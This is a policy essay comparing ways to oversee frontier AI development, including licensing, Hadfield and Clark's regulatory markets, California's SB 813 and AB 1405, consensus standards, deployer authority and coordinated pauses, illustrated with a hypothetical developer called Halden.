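Many people who want AI regulated doubt that governments can do it well. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue that governments struggle to recruit top engineers, and that government engineers would lack the incentives and support to invent new methods of oversight. Gillian Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is at Anthropic, which a regulator would oversee.

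The first part of this argument is too pessimistic. The UK's AI Security Institute found a way past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, so a government can evidently hire capable testers. Hadfield and Clark also report that China quickly turned its general rules on generative AI into numerical tests. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Each question bank has at least 500 questions. But listing forbidden questions is easier than testing whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. Hadfield and Clark also say the tests' effects on quality and cost are still unknown.

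Speed is a more serious problem, since a two-month review would last longer than the typical leading model stays in first place. However, a licensing law would also hold up Halden's American rivals, so a two-month review for all of them would change their relative positions much less than a delay at Halden alone. Licensing would hurt customers waiting for a useful product, small developers without a compliance department, and the whole American industry if foreign companies kept going.

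An agency can also come to serve the industry it regulates, which economists call capture. Hadfield and Clark mention lobbying, campaign money, shared professional networks and regulators' dependence on companies for information as causes. An AI agency would be especially vulnerable, because it would deal with the same few companies every month and its best testers could probably earn far more at those companies. Their example is the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The American aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own complex systems, and before the crashes government inspectors had repeatedly reported that the regulator's oversight was inadequate.

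Approval by a captured agency can do harm even if the company would have released the model anyway. Customers may take fewer precautions with a licensed model, and after an accident Halden could show a court its licence as proof of due care, much as the employers Edelman studied used their grievance procedures. If the agency had to publish its reasons for each approval, critics and courts could at least examine them.

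### How a regulatory market would work

Hadfield and Clark want governments to set the goals and private companies to work out how to reach them. They first published the idea in 2019, the year of OpenAI's GPT-2, and call it a regulatory market. Applied to their example of biological weapons, it would work like this:

1. **The government sets an outcome.** It can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle. Here the principle is "high confidence" that the best available attacks could not make a model help non-state groups produce dangerous toxins.
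2. **Private regulators apply for licences.** A government expert group examines their methods and decides what counts as high confidence. It can demand more as knowledge improves. It licenses several regulators so that they compete.
3. **Every frontier developer must hire one by a set date.** The developer pays, chooses and can switch.
4. **The private regulator imposes requirements.** It might attack the model itself, write rules or monitor the developer continuously. Its contract and the government's authorisation let it enforce these requirements and, in some cases, collect fines.
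5. **The government checks the private regulators.** It audits their results and can restrict, suspend or revoke their licences.

The main attraction is that people could make money by inventing better ways to test AI systems. Oversight might also be easier, since a government could watch five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand companies. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that the government would still need its own technical experts and a proper budget to tell good regulators from bad ones.

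Private regulators could also work across borders. In another of their examples, seven regulators check facial recognition systems for bias. Some examine the training data, some run statistical tests on the results and one uses panels of people. A country that distrusts the panels can refuse that regulator a licence, and a company picks a regulator licensed in the countries where it wants to sell. Governments wouldn't have to agree on one standard, which could help where the United States and China are unlikely to agree.

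### Would private regulators go easy on their clients?

On 25 May, Halden's private regulator could refuse to approve the model, and Halden could start looking for another. Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on strictness, because each keeps its licence only if it achieves the outcome the government sets. This is plausible for car accidents, which a government can count, but much less convincing for biological attacks, which may not happen for years even if every regulator is careless.

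They recognise the danger and point out that the credit rating agencies that failed before the 2008 financial crisis had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors. But New York's vehicle testing stations did have oversight and still passed slightly more cars when they had more rivals nearby, so some oversight is evidently not enough.

Suppose a private regulator makes $5 million a year in profit from each of its two clients. By promising to be lenient, it could win a third client and make another $5 million this year. If it loses its licence, it forgoes $10 million a year for the next five years, or $50 million. Leniency then pays whenever the chance of losing the licence is below 10%. If the government is willing to revoke the licence in only one of every four cases it catches, it must catch at least 40% of cases to deter leniency.

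A government may well hesitate to revoke a private regulator's license. If there are three private regulators in the market, closing one could leave some developers without anyone to approve their models, and those developers would complain loudly. Hadfield and Clark say that competition between regulators is hard to sustain when only two or three companies develop a particular type of AI. Not many more companies than that develop frontier models.

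The government could catch lenient private regulators without waiting for a disaster by giving each one a model with ten flaws that government testers had already found, and counting how many it reported. Suppose a careful regulator finds each flaw 90% of the time and a careless one 50% of the time. If the pass mark were eight, the careful regulator would pass about 93% of the time and the careless one about 5% of the time. This is similar to the repeat measurements in Gujarat. However, a regulator might recognise the test and work harder than usual, much as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests and reduced their emissions during them.

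Assigning private regulators at random would remove the client's leverage over them, but also much of the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. Halden could instead choose its main regulator while the government picked another at random to repeat a fifth of the tests. That would preserve some reward for developing better methods without letting Halden choose everyone who checks its model.

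### What California enacted

Two California laws of 9 September 2026 contain parts of this design. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", outside bodies with expertise in assessing AI risks. But no developer has to hire one, under the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. An earlier version, described in a California Assembly committee analysis, would have created a new commission for AI standards and safety, but the final law gives the work to an existing agency.

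The companies being assessed may pay these organisations at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but not the more ordinary problem in Gujarat, where auditors hoped the same factory would hire them again.

Developers may want an assessment anyway because it could help them in a lawsuit. If an AI system harms someone, an audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Halden could therefore pay for an audit partly to have evidence for its defence, and would naturally prefer an auditor likely to produce favourable evidence. Under this wording, a court could still ask what the auditor examined.

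AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may check the AI controls that companies need in order to comply with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors can't check their own work or have interests in the client that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Their reports must say what they didn't examine and where they lacked access, which would make it harder to present a review of Halden's organisation charts as a full audit. Licensed accountants can satisfy many of the rules by following their own professional standards.

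An early draft of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit, so they can apply as soon as they finish.

| | Hadfield and Clark's design | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers hire an outsider? | Yes | No | No |
| What does the government define? | The outcome | Who is qualified to assess AI risks | How auditors must behave and report |
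| May the company under review pay? | Yes | Yes, if payment doesn't depend on the result | Yes, at a reasonable rate |
| Can the outsider impose requirements? | Yes | No | No |
| How can the government discipline the outsider? | Restrict, suspend or revoke the licence | Suspend or end the designation | Remove it from the registry and refer it to the Attorney General |

Illinois has required developers to buy audits, and California has begun to decide who is qualified to sell them. Neither state gives auditors a government-defined level of safety to enforce. Hadfield and Clark's design depends most on that requirement, because without it private regulators can compete by being easy to satisfy.

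### Consensus standards as a second-best choice

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, would rely less on government and more on voluntary standards, which engineers, companies, academics and civil society groups usually negotiate in specialised organisations. Such standards already govern much of the internet, mobile networks and encryption. Some are technical, such as a procedure for testing safety, and others cover how an organisation manages its risks.

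Mueller and Yoo don't claim that governing by standards would be ideal. The best system would be democratic, expert, quick, precise and cheap to enforce, but these qualities conflict. For instance, democratic procedures take time, and the people who know most about a technology often have a financial interest in it. They therefore compare standards with regulation as it works in practice, and argue that standards do better on decentralised governance, expertise, adaptability and international reach. They concede that standards aren't binding and that industry can capture them, but think that good procedures and government support can make both problems manageable.

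The comparison is fair in principle, since standards and regulators should be judged by the same measure. But the success of internet standards is a weak precedent for AI safety. A phone that ignores the standard for mobile networks can't make calls, so its maker has an immediate reason to comply. If Halden ignored a standard for testing biological risks, its model would work just as well and might go on sale sooner. In the terms used by Askell and colleagues, internet standards mostly help companies that already want to coordinate, while a safety standard has to bind companies that would gain by breaking it.

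Management standards resemble the formal compliance model, whose weaknesses prompted these proposals, even more closely. They specify structures, processes and practices, all of which a company can adopt without giving anyone the power to stop a launch.

Hadfield and Clark also object that technical committees end up deciding political questions. For example, an international standards document on AI bias offers statistical measures of bias, which courts treat as a question of law and evidence. Companies can also better afford to take part than most other groups can. Hadfield and Clark cite research finding that industry supplied 60% to 65% of the responses to proposals for American accounting standards.

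Standards are more promising as a supplement to someone else's authority. A licensing agency would have to decide how many successful attacks are too many, and a committee of specialists could probably write a better test than a legislature. The EU already leaves much of the AI Act's technical detail to standards bodies, and under AB 1405, auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist.

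### Authority for the organisation that uses the AI

Banks, hospitals and public agencies increasingly use AI agents that can send files, change software or grant access to systems. Wang (2026) argues in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that the organisation deploying an agent should have the final say over its important actions, because it knows the circumstances and is accountable for the result. Suppose a bank's agent wants to send a customer's file to an outside law firm. The bank can find out whether it has approved that firm and whether the receiving account belongs to the firm or to one of its employees, but the model's developer can't.

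Under the scheme Wang favours, the bank would record whether each such action was permissible, what assumptions the bank made, who approved it and what happened. The bank could use the same kind of record with any supplier's model. This would help with a problem Frimpong described, in which a bank remains responsible for its loans while control over the system passes to the vendor. Wang cites an IBM survey in which two-thirds of technology executives said they were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control.

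Wang compares official frameworks from the EU, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada, and finds that they generally divide responsibility between developers and users. Wang then judges the two kinds of authority on six criteria, and deployers do better on five. This is partly because of the criteria chosen, one of which is whether the system works across different suppliers' software, a main selling point of the record-keeping scheme. Wang acknowledges being closer to this scheme than to the alternatives and warns that this may have biased the interpretation.

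Developers best meet the remaining criterion, seeing dangerous capabilities early, so Wang leaves decisions about releasing a model, making it more powerful or giving it dangerous tools to the developer or another "upstream authority". The proposal therefore doesn't govern training, which takes place before the bank has anything to approve. In July's break-in, OpenAI was both the developer and the organisation running the agents, so giving final authority to the deployer would have left the decision with OpenAI.

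Wang's argument also assumes that the deployer suffers when things go wrong. A bank that leaks its customers' files will face lawsuits and pressure from regulators. But someone who uses Halden's model to make a weapon is also deploying it, and most of the harm falls on other people. Giving deployers authority therefore works better for mistakes by responsible organisations than for the deliberate misuse that frontier safety frameworks are partly meant to prevent.

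### Stopping together

A joint pause would be much cheaper than stopping alone, and no company would have to stop first. If Halden's rivals stopped for the same eight weeks, and this cut Halden's loss from 5% of its weekly revenue to 1%, the delay would cost a fifth as much.

In his September essay promising embedded evaluators, Amodei also called for AI companies to coordinate the pace of development and for countries to cooperate. Coordination might be needed because his own company's promises to delay, set out in Anthropic's February framework, depend on what its competitors are doing. A credible agreement would give Anthropic that information.

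The agreement would need a common rule for ending a pause as well as for starting one. OpenAI decided for itself in August that its safeguards were good enough. If each company did the same during a joint pause, the first to declare itself safe would get a head start, and the others would feel pressure to reach the same conclusion soon after. A fixed end date would be simple but might come too soon. An outside body could judge whether each company was ready, but the companies would have to accept its authority.

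Cheating is easy to see if an agreement covers only releases, since a company can't secretly sell a model to millions of people. But companies could still train new models and use them internally, and a pause in training is harder to check. If inspectors had a 20% chance each week of noticing a forbidden training run, they would catch an eight-week run about 83% of the time but a one-week run only 20% of the time. Agreements are therefore harder to enforce against short experiments, from which a company might still learn a great deal. Evaluators like METR's team at Anthropic could help if competitors trusted them and every participant gave them similar access.

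American antitrust law is another obstacle, because it restricts agreements between competitors that limit competition, and good intentions are not a general defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Suspicion of such agreements is reasonable. In 1969, the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. AI companies could similarly use a "safety pause" to protect their prices or keep out a new competitor.

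Companies could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular agreement, and Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. A narrow agreement, with public danger thresholds and no discussion of prices or customers, would be easier to defend than a general promise to slow down. If a law ordered every developer to pause, the companies wouldn't need an agreement with one another. Licensing can therefore do some of what joint pacing is meant to do, with less legal risk for the companies.

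Neither approach binds a developer in another country. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had always trailed the American frontier by at least four months, or about 17 weeks. If Chinese developers kept working at the same speed, American developers could pause once for eight weeks and stay ahead, but a second such pause would use up nearly all of that minimum lead. Frequent pauses would therefore need China's participation or a longer lead. Amodei has supported tighter export controls on advanced chips, partly to preserve what Wang calls "safety buffers". Such controls might give American developers time to pause, but they could also make China less willing to join a pause.

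Hadfield and Clark note that China does regulate AI, contrary to a common claim, so cooperation isn't hopeless. But most of the Chinese rules they describe concern online content and consumer protection. A government that is strict about what chatbots may say won't necessarily slow the development of its most powerful models. No court would have power over both sides of an agreement between countries, either, so each side would have to be able to detect cheating and resume work if it found any.

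### The White House accord

The voluntary accord that six companies signed in September 2026 instead relies on each company having internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These resemble the structures that companies already had or that the EU Code encourages. None of them makes rivals wait, so a company that stops first is still at the same disadvantage.

The accord could still be useful. Six companies made the same promises in public, which gives journalists, employees and shareholders a common standard to hold them to. A board committee that received an auditor's findings directly might learn about a problem that managers would rather keep quiet. A company could also choose to give the committee a veto.

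Halden could sign the accord, appoint the auditor, set up the committee and still launch on 1 June, even if the committee advised against it. The auditor might later confirm that the committee had met and received the test results. A licensing law would require Halden to get the agency's approval before the launch, while a joint pause would also keep its rival from launching that week.
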